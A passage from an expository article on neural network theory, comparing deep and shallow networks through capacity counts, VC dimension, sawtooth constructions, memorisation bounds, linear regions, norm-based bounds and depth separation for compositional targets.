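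The same reasoning shows that the shallow network has more capacity than the one with layers of 500 and 3,000 units. It does not settle the case of two layers of 1,000, whose capacity is between 0.97 and 2.00 billion bits. So narrow layers can certainly reduce capacity, but the claim that depth alone does not reduce it is certain only up to a constant factor. Since that constant is the same for every depth, any hidden loss of capacity cannot keep growing as layers are added.

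Baldi and Vershynin point out that many deep networks used in practice have layers narrower than their input, and so fall short of the maximum. They infer that such networks "do not require W independent examples for their training". This is their argument for structural regularisation with a fixed number of weights, and it applies equally to a shallow network with a narrow layer.

### Regions and labels

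The other half of the argument concerns the kind of functions that deep networks compute. Baldi and Vershynin describe these as fewer but "smoother and more sophisticated". They support "more sophisticated" with a theorem by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir that some functions need an exponentially wide network with one hidden layer but only a moderately wide one with two. To explain the general idea, they let the inputs be any real numbers.

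Each unit in the first hidden layer then divides the input space in two along a flat boundary. Together the boundaries cut the space into regions, and all inputs in a region produce the same binary code in the first hidden layer. Later layers receive only this code, so the network's output is constant within each region, however many layers follow. The later layers determine whether each region gets a 1 or a 0.

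With a single input, hidden layers after the first do not extend the range of functions a network can compute. A first hidden layer of three units cuts the number line into four intervals, and suitable weights give these the codes 000, 100, 110 and 111 from left to right. An output unit can then label the intervals in any way. One hidden layer of 100 units can therefore compute every yes/no function with up to 100 jumps, whereas ten hidden layers of ten units allow at most ten jumps. The deep network's functions are simpler in this case, but the shallow network can compute all of them too.

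Labelling becomes harder with two inputs. One hundred hidden units divide the plane with 100 lines into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, which can be labelled in 2^5,051 ways. An output unit with 100 inputs could have a capacity of about 10,000 bits if it received all 2^100 possible codes, but it receives at most 5,051. This limits its capacity to 100 × log₂ 5,051, or about 1,230 bits, and a tighter version of the same bound gives about 711. For any given set of lines, the output unit therefore cannot produce the great majority of labellings.

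A second hidden layer removes this restriction if it is wide enough. A threshold unit can recognise a single code, so the second hidden layer can have one unit for each region that should get a 1, and the output unit can compute "or". If more than half of the regions should get a 1, the second hidden layer can instead recognise the regions that should get a 0, and the output unit can reverse the answer. So 2,525 units in the second hidden layer are enough for any labelling of the 5,051 regions.

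A network with one hidden layer cannot compute some patterns, however wide the layer is. Suppose two lines cross, and the target is 1 in two opposite quarters of the plane and 0 in the other two. Consider a point very close to the crossing and its mirror image on the opposite side. A hidden unit whose boundary passes through the crossing outputs 1 for exactly one of the two points, and any other hidden unit gives the same output for both, and for every other point near the crossing. The output unit's weighted inputs for the two points therefore have the same sum for every such pair. But the sums cannot be equal, because both inputs must reach the threshold when the pair lies in the quarters labelled 1, and both must fall short when it lies in the other quarters. With two hidden layers, the pattern takes only five units: two for the lines, two to recognise the codes 11 and 00, and one to compute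 "or".

This advantage of depth may stop at two hidden layers. Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, proved that two hidden layers of threshold units can represent every function that is constant on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces. With two or more inputs, one hidden layer cannot represent them all. Further layers add no new functions, but they leave open whether more layers could make some networks smaller. For binary inputs, Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, report that researchers have established an advantage for deeper threshold networks only between one and two hidden layers. Nobody has shown that the functions become still more sophisticated in threshold networks with ten or a hundred layers.

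The number of regions also changes differently from the function count. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 2 million weights, one hidden layer of 2,000 units can create about 2^1,999 regions. Two layers of 1,000 can create only 2^1,000, although the formula gives both networks the same capacity. Seven layers of 500 can create 2^500.

### From fewer functions to less overfitting

For a smaller class of functions to limit overfitting, it has to be small compared with the data. A standard bound, which Wilson uses, makes this precise. Before seeing the data, give each function a probability P, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function training selects has a generalisation gap of at most

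**√((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)**

If all 2^C functions of an architecture get the same probability, ln(1/P) is C × ln 2. To guarantee a gap of no more than ten percentage points, the shallow network with 2.00 billion bits needs about 69 billion training examples, and the deep one with 1.25 billion bits needs about 43 billion. Both numbers are far larger than most training sets. With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap that small only if the capacity is below about 1,440 bits.

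The function count also overestimates how much data learning requires. For a single threshold unit with 1,000 inputs, the same calculation gives about 34 million examples. But Xie proved that about 2,000 well-chosen labelled examples are enough, on average, to distinguish one of the unit's functions from all the others.

Counting only the different ways a network can label the training examples is more useful. With W weights and n examples, this count is at most W log₂ n bits. For 50,000 examples log₂ n is 15.6, so a network with 2 million weights has a limit of about 31 million bits, whether it has one hidden layer of 2,000 units or seven of 500. Only a layer with fewer than 16 units would lower the limit, so the 500-unit layers do not, although they are narrow compared with the 1,000 inputs. The difference between 2.00 and 1.25 billion bits comes from the networks' behaviour on all 2^1,000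 possible inputs, nearly all of which will never appear in a dataset.

An upper limit cannot show that the deep network memorises as well as the shallow one. Vershynin's theorem comes closer by guaranteeing that a network can fit any yes/no labels on K well-separated examples if it has at least a constant times K(log K)⁵ weights, not counting those that lead into the first two hidden layers. Depth does not appear in this condition, and the theorem rules out only exponentially narrow layers.

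In the proof, the early layers have random weights and high thresholds, so each unit outputs 1 for only a few examples. Even fairly similar examples therefore get codes with little overlap. Each unit in a later layer then learns the labels of a separate batch of examples, and the network combines their answers. Moderately narrow layers do no harm because the method still works when a narrow layer feeds a much wider one.

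The theorem is about very large networks. Its constants are unspecified, and for 50,000 examples the factor (log K)⁵ is about 150,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a network with 2 million weights. Still, the theorem weakens the case for linking the function count to overfitting. A layer half as wide as the input enormously reduces the number of functions, but it does not prevent memorisation in a large enough network.

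A second condition is that the smaller class must contain the target, or something close to it. A chain of single-unit layers has the smallest capacity of all and therefore the best guarantee on the gap, but it can only separate inputs with one flat boundary. On a complicated task it would do badly on both training and test examples. A class of a thousand functions picked at random would have an even better guarantee and be useless. The count does not distinguish useful functions from useless ones, so it cannot show that deep networks keep the useful ones. Baldi and Vershynin believe that the functions people meet in practice are a tiny and especially interesting fraction of all functions, and that deep networks can "focus" on them. Their theorems do not cover this claim, which depends on what real targets are like.

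They also do not prove that the functions are smoother. They offer the account of regions as an intuitive picture, and it establishes only a limit on the number of regions. That limit matters when there are few inputs. In two dimensions, a first hidden layer of ten units creates at most 56 regions, so the network has to give many neighbouring points the same label. With 1,000 inputs and 500 units, the limit is 2^500, which is more than enough to give each of 50,000 photographs its own region. In this picture, a deep network has fewer regions but more freedom in labelling them. These tendencies could work against each other, because the network could use that freedom to memorise noise.

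Wilson argues that restricting the class is unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He compared three ways of fitting curves to data: a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that increases for higher powers. On three problems of varying complexity and with varying amounts of data, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others. It can represent everything the unpenalised degree-15 polynomial can, but it uses the higher powers only when fitting the data requires them. This is consistent with the bound above, which gives a good guarantee for a function with a high prior probability P even in an enormous class. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) similarly argues that the hard limits on what a large language model can represent matter less than its inductive biases within those limits.

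These objections are not decisive, because Baldi and Vershynin offer structural regularisation only as a partial explanation and accept that stochastic gradient descent contributes too. Their results still correct the belief that deep networks succeed because they compute more functions than shallow ones with the same number of units.

Their method also identifies networks that cannot memorise however they are trained. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and a first hidden layer of ten units, followed by any number of layers of any width. On 50,000 examples, each of the ten units has at most about 1,560 bits of choice. The first hidden layer produces at most 1,024 codes, so the layers above it add at most 1,024 bits, even with a billion weights. The total is at most about 16,600 bits, too few to fit every yes/no labelling of 50,000 examples. Such a network may have many more weights than training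 examples, which is the situation structural regularisation was meant to explain. However, the limit comes from one very narrow layer near the input, and it is the same whether one or a hundred hidden layers follow.

It also depends on threshold units, because a narrow ReLU layer does not necessarily lose information. For ReLU networks with a fixed number of weights, some measures of capacity even increase with depth.

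## Capacity of ReLU networks by VC dimension, memorisation and weight size

One of these measures is the VC dimension. With threshold units, the largest VC dimension that W weights (including biases) allow is of order W log W, whatever the depth D. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that with ReLU units the largest VC dimension is of order W × D × log W, unless D is almost as large as W. For a fixed number of weights, a deeper ReLU network can therefore have a larger VC dimension. This is the maximum over architectures with a given W and D, so a particular deep network may have a much smaller VC dimension.

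### Why ReLU units gain from depth

The extra factor D comes from how the units' outputs change when the inputs are fixed and the weights vary. A threshold unit's output changes only when its weights cross a boundary. Between boundaries, the next layer receives the same values, so only that layer's own weights affect its output. A ReLU unit's output keeps changing between boundaries, and this change affects every later layer. In the proof of the upper bound, each weight therefore counts once in a threshold network, but in a ReLU network it counts once for its own layer and once more for every later layer.

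In their upper bound, Bartlett and colleagues replace D with an "effective depth", the number of layers from a weight to the output, averaged over all weights. Weights near the input therefore add most to the bound. The table gives this bound for two networks from the previous section, each with 1,000 inputs and one output. Both have 2,004,001 parameters, including biases.

| Hidden layers | D | Effective depth | Upper limit on VC dimension, ReLU units | Function count by the formula, threshold units |
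|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 73 million | 2.00 billion bits |
| Seven of 500 | 8 | 5.4 | 229 million | 1.25 billion bits |

The shallow network has the higher function count with threshold units. With ReLU units, the deep network has the larger upper bound on VC dimension, but this does not show that its VC dimension is larger.

A construction by Bartlett and colleagues shows this for some networks. One part of the network's input selects one of 10,000 stored numbers, and the other selects one of 100 positions. The stored numbers are weights of the first unit, and each has 100 binary digits. The first unit passes on the selected number, and the later layers strip off its digits one at a time and output the digit at the selected position. The digits can be chosen to give the 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible inputs any labels, so the VC dimension is at least 1,000,000,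 although the network has only 13,202 parameters, in 503 layers.

The upper bounds in the same paper limit the VC dimension of any ReLU network with one hidden layer and 13,202 parameters to about 560,000. If every unit in the deep network were a threshold unit, the limit would be about 231,000. Bartlett and colleagues note that threshold units can match the ReLU result if the network also contains units that pass on a number unchanged. The extra capacity thus comes from sending real numbers through many layers, which a network of only threshold units cannot do.

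### The sawtooth

A simple function of one variable shows what many layers can do with a real number. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) builds a "fold" from three ReLU units:

**f(z) = ReLU(2 ReLU(z) − 4 ReLU(z − ½))**

The fold f(z) rises in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at z = 1. Its output covers the whole range from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½, and again as z goes from ½ to 1, so applying the fold again to that output produces a complete tooth on each half. Each further fold doubles the number of teeth, so k folds give 2ᵏ straight pieces from 3k units.

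Twenty folds take 60 units and give 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend to the graph, so the same function needs 1,048,575 hidden units. Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), shows more generally that adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one into the other can multiply them.

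Telgarsky also proved that shallower networks cannot approximate the sawtooth closely unless they have very many units. For every whole number k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that differs from the output of every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units by at least 1/64, averaged over inputs between 0 and 1. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, and a 20-layer network has an average error of at least 1/64 even with a million units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this with classical results on logic circuits, where reducing the number of layers can also make the required size grow exponentially.

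Threshold units cannot build the sawtooth this way, because each fold depends on the exact position of z within a piece, and a threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1.

A network can memorise far less than its number of pieces suggests. The 60-unit sawtooth has a million pieces, but a few dozen weights determine all of them, so the network cannot place them independently. Telgarsky showed that with random labels, once the number of examples exceeds roughly W × D² times a constant and a logarithmic factor, every setting of the weights almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. For a given number of weights, the VC dimension grows only about linearly with depth, while the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

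### Memorising with few weights

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a network can fit under every labelling. It depends on one favourable set, and a real dataset of the same size may be harder to memorise. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that the difference is small for deep ReLU networks. A network with √n weights, up to logarithmic factors, can fit any labels on n examples. This network is 12 units wide and has about √n layers. The VC bounds imply that no ReLU network can do this with substantially fewer weights.

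The theorem requires a minimum distance between any two examples and a maximum length for each example. The number of weights depends only logarithmically on these limits and on the number of classes. The number of inputs must also be at most of order √n, since a network needs at least one weight per input. Some condition on the data is unavoidable, because Eduardo Sontag had already proved that some sets of n points require of order n weights.

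The construction has three stages.

1. The first layers project all the examples onto a line, leaving a distance of at least 2 between neighbours.
2. The network divides the line into about √n intervals with about √n examples each. For each interval it stores two very long numbers, one containing the positions of the examples and the other their labels. Given an input, it retrieves the two numbers for that input's interval.
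3. The remaining layers use Telgarsky's fold to read the positions one after another. When a position matches the input, the network reads the corresponding label from the other number and outputs it.

The network needs so many layers because it reads the digits in sequence. With a smaller depth D, it can run many digit-reading subnetworks in parallel, and needs about n/D weights in total. The table applies this to a million examples with yes/no labels, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It counts only connections with nonzero weights.

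| Depth | Weights | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few layers | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The total number of bits stays the same because the weights must store one bit for each label. Depth reduces the number of weights only by using more bits in each.

A few layers are enough to reduce the number of units needed for memorisation, though not the number of weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can memorise most datasets of n examples with about √n hidden units. For a million examples, that is on the order of a thousand units in each hidden layer and a million weights between the two layers. A network with two hidden layers can therefore memorise far more than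 one with a single hidden layer and the same number of units, but most of that advantage disappears when the two networks have the same number of weights.

The precision of the weights limits the advantage of depth in practice. Vardi and colleagues proved that if each weight has B bits, the VC dimension is at most of order WB + W log W, which does not depend on depth. For a given architecture, W weights of B bits have only 2^(WB) possible settings, so the network can produce at most 2^(WB) labellings of any set of points, and its VC dimension is at most WB. At 32 bits per parameter, this is about 64 million for each of the two networks with 2,004,001 parameters. Both limits in the earlier table, 73 million and 229 million, are higher than this, so they do not show an advantage for the deeper network at ordinary precision.

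Trained networks seem to use far fewer bits, fewer than four per parameter in the transformers that Morris and colleagues trained on random sequences. Vardi and colleagues left open whether standard training can ever find solutions that memorise n examples with far fewer than n weights.

### Linear regions in typical networks

The sawtooth also depends on exact weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases, and most of the teeth vanished. They also proved that, for ReLU networks with random starting weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth.

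A unit creates a new piece wherever its weighted input crosses the level at which the unit switches on. It creates many pieces only if the input crosses that level many times, which requires either very steep slopes or a level that lies within a narrow band of oscillations. Random weights rarely produce either, so each unit adds about one piece, whichever layer it is in.

Hanin and Rolnick checked this by training fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. They counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a random training image, averaging over 100 lines in each of six runs. Before training, the number of pieces was almost equal to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, staying within a small factor of its starting value for 20 passes through the data. The networks reached 95–98% test accuracy.

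Their follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), covers regions in more than one dimension. With N hidden units and n₁ inputs, the average number of regions is at most about N^n₁/n₁!, again regardless of depth. For two inputs, this bound is about N²/2.

The paper also tests whether memorisation increases the number of pieces. One experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, 96 in total, and replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones. Each unit in a layer can add at most one bend within each existing piece, so a line could have up to 33³ = 35,937 pieces. The expected number was 96, and the measured numbers stayed close to it. Networks with more random labels to memorise had only slightly more pieces.

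In another test, the same architecture was trained on random yes/no labels for up to several thousand random points on a plane. The expected number of regions was 96²/2 = 4,608. Training increased the number of regions by at most a small factor, even though more regions would have helped to fit the labels. With the largest number of points, the network failed to learn the labels at all.

These results are evidence against the idea that deep ReLU networks in practice use the exponentially many pieces that their architecture allows. With the same number of units, a typical deep network divides the input space about as finely as a shallow one, and Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help optimisation more than it extends what networks express. However, the theorem assumes that the slopes inside the network stay moderate, which holds at the start of training if the layers are wide compared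 with the depth. Very deep, narrow networks may violate this assumption, and after training begins only the measurements support the claim.

The number of regions is also a poor indicator of overfitting. A network that had memorised random labels had nearly as many regions as one that had learned the real labels, but its generalisation gap must have been far larger. Deep and shallow networks with the same number of regions could therefore overfit to different degrees.

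### Bounds that use the size of the weights

A bound that depends on the trained weights can differ between two networks with the same architecture. The simplest case is a linear predictor, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If its weight vector has length at most M and every input has length at most R, the generalisation gap is at most of order MR/√n. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, so a predictor with a million small weights can have a better guarantee than one with ten large weights.

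For networks, theorists replace M with a product of norms, one for each layer. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. For example, a layer that copies 100 inputs to 100 units has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a bound proportional to 2^(D − 1) times the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Their proof uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random +1 and −1 labels on the training examples. The proof removes one layer at a time, and each removal multiplies the bound by 2.

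Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the factor of 2ᴰ to √(2D ln 2) + 1. They applied an exponential function before removing the layers and took the logarithm afterwards. The factors of 2 then multiply inside the logarithm and contribute only D ln 2, which a suitable choice of scale reduces to about √D.

| Depth | Factor in the 2015 bound | Factor in the 2017 bound |
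|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 128 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 12.8 |

Golowich and colleagues also showed that the remaining factor is sometimes an artefact of the proof. A chain of single ReLU units computes the same functions as one ReLU unit with a suitable weight vector, so its capacity depends on the product of the norms and not on its length. For general networks, they derived a bound with no explicit dependence on depth by approximating the deep network with a shallow one followed by a function of a single variable. But this bound falls more slowly as the number of examples n grows, in proportion to 1/n^¼ instead of 1/√n, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four times.

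The product of norms itself still usually grows with depth. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product is 2ᴰ, and real layers often have much larger norms. If the two networks with 2,004,001 parameters have random weights at the standard starting scale for ReLU networks (a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit), the product is about 89 for the shallow network and about 45 billion for the deep one. The improvement from 128 to 4.3 is small compared with that growth.

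Golowich and colleagues showed that the class of all networks with given norms has a complexity at least proportional to this product, so a better proof cannot remove it. They also proved that limiting only the spectral norms cannot give a bound that is independent of width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the others. However, for the class of networks it starts from, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the square of the norm.

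Depth also offers little or no saving on the sawtooth when size is measured by a norm that *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines in its own way. The sawtooth's slope doubles with each fold, and the paper shows that the norm needed to represent it grows exponentially with the number of folds at any depth from two layers up. If the fold is scaled down to half its height or less, repeating it adds no teeth and only shrinks the first one. A limit on the size of the weights therefore rules out the sawtooth, which was the best example of the power of depth.

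According to *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), norm-based bounds can improve on the VC dimension only when the weights have some special structure, and not when they look random. A well-known spectral-norm bound from the same year contains a factor of at least √(D³/n), where D is the depth and n is the number of training examples. Golowich and colleagues point out that this bound gives no useful guarantee once the depth reaches about the cube root of n, or about 37 layers for 50,000 examples, even if the product of norms stays constant.

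### Testing the bounds as rankings

A bound can be much too large and still be useful for comparing networks, as long as it is larger for those that overfit more. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested over 40 complexity measures for this property. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to the same training loss on two collections of small images, varying depth, width and five training settings. They then ranked the networks by each measure and compared that ranking with the ranking by generalisation gap.

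Many norm-based measures were poor predictors of the gap. The bound based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with a worse guarantee tended to overfit less. Measures of sharpness, which is how quickly the training error rises when the weights change slightly, were the best predictors overall.

The study also shows that a measure can look like a general explanation of overfitting when it mostly reflects the number of layers. Scores run from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. A measure that captured only the effect of depth, and ranked equally deep networks at random, would have scored 0.362. Its score fell to 0.11 when Jiang and colleagues instead changed one setting at a time and averaged the results.

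*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) defines a "Riemannian dimension" for each trained network and shows that the generalisation gap is at most of order √(Riemannian dimension/n). Roughly, each layer of weights contributes the sum of the widths of the two layers it connects, multiplied by the effective rank of its inputs. The effective rank is the number of independent directions in which those inputs vary appreciably across the data. The VC bound instead multiplies the product of the two widths by the depth, so the new bound is much smaller when the effective ranks are low.

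Li and Xu varied width in fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, trained on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven each had the width shown in the table. The spectral-norm column gives the value of the 2017 spectral-norm bound.

| Width | Gap (points) | Parameters (million) | VC dimension (billion) | Spectral norm (10¹⁵) | Riemannian dimension (million) |
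|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05 | 6.0 | 0.93 | 3.1 | 64.3 |
| 128 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 0.96 | 2.7 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 1.91 | 6.7 | 1.06 | 2.1 | 55.9 |
| 512 | 1.86 | 8.4 | 1.35 | 2.4 | 53.2 |
| 1,024 | 2.15 | 14.2 | 2.34 | 4.8 | 52.7 |
| 2,048 | 1.60 | 35.2 | 6.12 | 10.0 | 49.7 |
| 4,096 | 2.10 | 114.9 | 21.33 | 14.7 | 48.0 |

The Riemannian dimension falls steadily while the number of parameters grows nineteenfold. Li and Xu take this as an explanation of why larger networks do not overfit more. But the generalisation gap shows no clear trend. Ranking the networks by Riemannian dimension puts 11 of the 21 pairs in the right order of gap, about as many as guessing would.

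The depth experiments used residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that carry signals past groups of layers. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and differed only in their number of layers, which appears in their names.

| Network | Gap (points) | Parameters (million) | VC dimension (billion) | Riemannian dimension (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
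| ResNet-20 | 7.52 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 6.95 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-44 | 6.27 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.37 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-74 | 6.15 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.76 | 1.72 | 2.72 | 2.6 |

Here the gap does shrink as the networks get deeper. The VC dimension rises fortyfold over the same range, so it ranks the networks in almost exactly the reverse order of their gaps. The VC dimension can rank architectures by what they could memorise in the worst case, but it does not predict which of these trained networks overfits more. The Riemannian dimension is a real improvement, putting 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order, although the simple rule "deeper is better" gets 14 right.

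Li and Xu's method of calculating ranks also leaves some doubt about the trend. To save memory, they capped each ResNet layer's estimated rank at an eighth of the layer's dimensions. In ResNet-20, every rank they list equals that cap, so the true ranks may be higher. In the deepest networks, the rank they list for the input images is zero, compared with 384 in ResNet-20. All the networks trained on the same images, so simpler images cannot explain the drop. The calculation scales each rank by the norms of the later layers and ignores variation below a chosen threshold, and either the scaling or the threshold could have caused the drop.

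The new bound is still too loose to serve as a guarantee. Even without its constants, it is about 7 for ResNet-110 and about 28 for the widest MNIST network, while the gap can never exceed 1. The version that uses only the training data also depends on a condition that Li and Xu have not proved for real networks and list as an open problem.

Neither experiment compares deep and shallow networks of the same size. ResNet-110 has more than six times as many parameters as ResNet-20, so its smaller gap could come from the extra parameters as well as from the extra layers.

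## Targets that are built up in stages

A smaller class of functions helps prediction only if it still contains the target or something close to it. Deep networks meet this condition for some targets that are computed in stages, where each stage uses the results of the one before.

### A function of distance

The theorem that Baldi and Vershynin cited in support of depth comes from *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015). Its target function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. With n₁ inputs, a network with two hidden layers can compute this function with a width proportional to n₁^4.75. A network with one hidden layer cannot bring its mean squared error below a fixed constant unless its width is at least of order e^(c × n₁), where c is another constant. Doubling the number of inputs multiplies the first width by about 27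 but squares the exponential. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not establish how many inputs are needed for the difference to matter.

The computation is straightforward with two hidden layers. The first layer uses several units per input to approximate that input's square. The squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer turns this one number into the output.

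The proof that one hidden layer is not enough uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves, each with a direction and a frequency. The output of a hidden unit changes in only one direction, so all its waves lie along one line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir chose the distribution of inputs so that each line thickens into a tube of fixed radius. The waves of a network with m hidden units therefore lie inside m tubes. The target looks much the same from every direction, so its waves spread evenly over all directions, and many of them have high frequencies. Far from the origin, the m tubes cover at most about m × e^(−n₁) of all directions. With n₁ = 50 inputs and a million hidden units, that is about 2 parts in 10¹⁶, leaving out constants, so the network can match almost none of the target's high-frequency part.

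Unlike the sawtooth result, the theorem covers threshold units as well as ReLUs, and it sets no limit on the size of the shallow network's weights. A shallow threshold network may therefore compute more functions than a deep one with the same number of units and still be unable to compute this target.

### A tree of two-variable functions

A broader class of targets comes from Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*. Their main example is a function of eight variables made of seven functions of two variables each:

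**f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))**

The functions form a binary tree. The first four each combine two inputs, the next two combine those results, and h₇ produces the output. Mhaskar and Poggio argue that vision has this structure because objects consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts, and nearby pixels tend to belong together.

Suppose each of the seven functions has r bounded derivatives, and the network's error must be at most ε for every input. Networks with one hidden layer of smooth units need on the order of ε^(−8/r) parameters to guarantee this accuracy for every equally smooth function of eight variables. A deep network with the same tree structure as the target needs only on the order of ε^(−2/r) parameters.

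The proof for the deep network builds it from seven small networks, one for each function. Each small network has only two inputs, so it needs few units. Its error passes up the tree, but the functions above have bounded slopes, so they can magnify it only by a limited factor. The total error therefore stays within a constant multiple of ε. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, call this "good propagation of errors".

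*Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) gives a version for ReLU units that requires only bounded slopes. The table applies it to the eight-variable tree, with slopes of at most 1 and constants left out.

| Largest error allowed | Units, one hidden layer | Units, matching deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 million | 700 |
| 0.05 | 26 billion | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 10 million billion | 70,000 |

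The two columns are not quite comparable, because the figures for one hidden layer are for approximating the hardest function of eight variables with bounded slopes, which need not have a tree structure. Some tree functions are easy for shallow networks. For example, the sum of eight inputs is a tree of additions, but two ReLU units can compute it exactly. Poggio and colleagues thought it natural to assume that shallow networks need exponentially many units for tree functions in general, but for lower bounds they relied on particular examples, including those of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir.

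A network with fewer units can also need fewer training examples. According to *Learning Functions* (2016), a deep network that matches a compositional target has a much smaller VC dimension than a shallow network of equal accuracy. For an error of 0.1, the tree-shaped network in the table has about 2,800 parameters and the shallow one about a billion. Classical guarantees require a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension, so they can cover the deep network with a training set of ordinary size but require at least hundreds of millions of examples for the shallow one. A shallow network might still learn from fewer examples if its weights are small.

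The tree-shaped network is a clear case of structural regularisation that works, because its architecture rules out most functions of eight variables but keeps the target. However, the designer has to know which inputs belong together. A deep network only has to contain the target's tree, not match it exactly. For example, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 400, 200 and 100 units contains the tree-shaped network needed for an error of 0.1. It has about 103,000 weights, so it is much less restricted than the tree-shaped network but still far smaller than the shallow one.

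An experiment by Poggio and colleagues suggests that the right connections matter more than depth alone. They trained two five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 in which each unit received input from only a small patch of the layer below. Only one of them shared weights across the image, as convolutional networks do. Both did much better than fully connected networks with two or five layers. Depth was not enough without local connections, and weight sharing was not the main source of the advantage.

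### The number of examples needed

We cannot tell from an approximation theorem which function training will select. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) compared how many examples ReLU networks with one and two hidden layers need. Both can be as wide as necessary, so neither has an advantage in the number of units. The learner looks for a network that fits the data and has a small sum of squared weights, as in training with weight decay.

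Their target function takes two unit vectors of p numbers each, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, scales the result and applies a sawtooth with 3p teeth. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can approximate the sum of products and the second can compute the sawtooth. The learner then needs on the order of p¹⁵/ε² examples to reach a mean squared error of ε. With one hidden layer, the expected error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples grows exponentially with p. This holds even if someone who knows the target chooses the best balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small.

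The shallow network fails because memorising the examples takes smaller weights than representing the target. Any good approximation of the target with one hidden layer has a sum of squared weights that grows exponentially with p, but a shallow network can fit n examples exactly with a sum that grows only slightly faster than n when p is large. Until n is exponentially large in p, a learner biased towards small weights will choose a network that fits the data about as well as the target does but predicts badly. This is ordinary overfitting, and a second hidden layer prevents it by allowing small weights to represent the target.

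The reverse does not happen. If the number of examples needed with one hidden layer grows polynomially with p, a polynomial number is also enough with two, because the extra layer can easily pass its input on unchanged. But the number that is guaranteed to be enough for the deeper network grows with roughly the sixth power of the number the shallower one needs. If the shallower network needs 1,000 examples, the guarantee for the deeper one requires about 10¹⁸. Parkinson and colleagues expect the true numbers to be much smaller. The result therefore rules out an exponential disadvantage for deeper networks, but they could still need many more examples on an easy target.

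The guarantee of p¹⁵ is also very weak, since p¹⁵ is already 10¹⁵ for p = 10. The target oscillates faster as p grows, so it may be unlike most practical targets. Parkinson and colleagues also assume that training finds the best balance between fit and weight size, and they leave open whether gradient descent would find it.

### Data with a hierarchy

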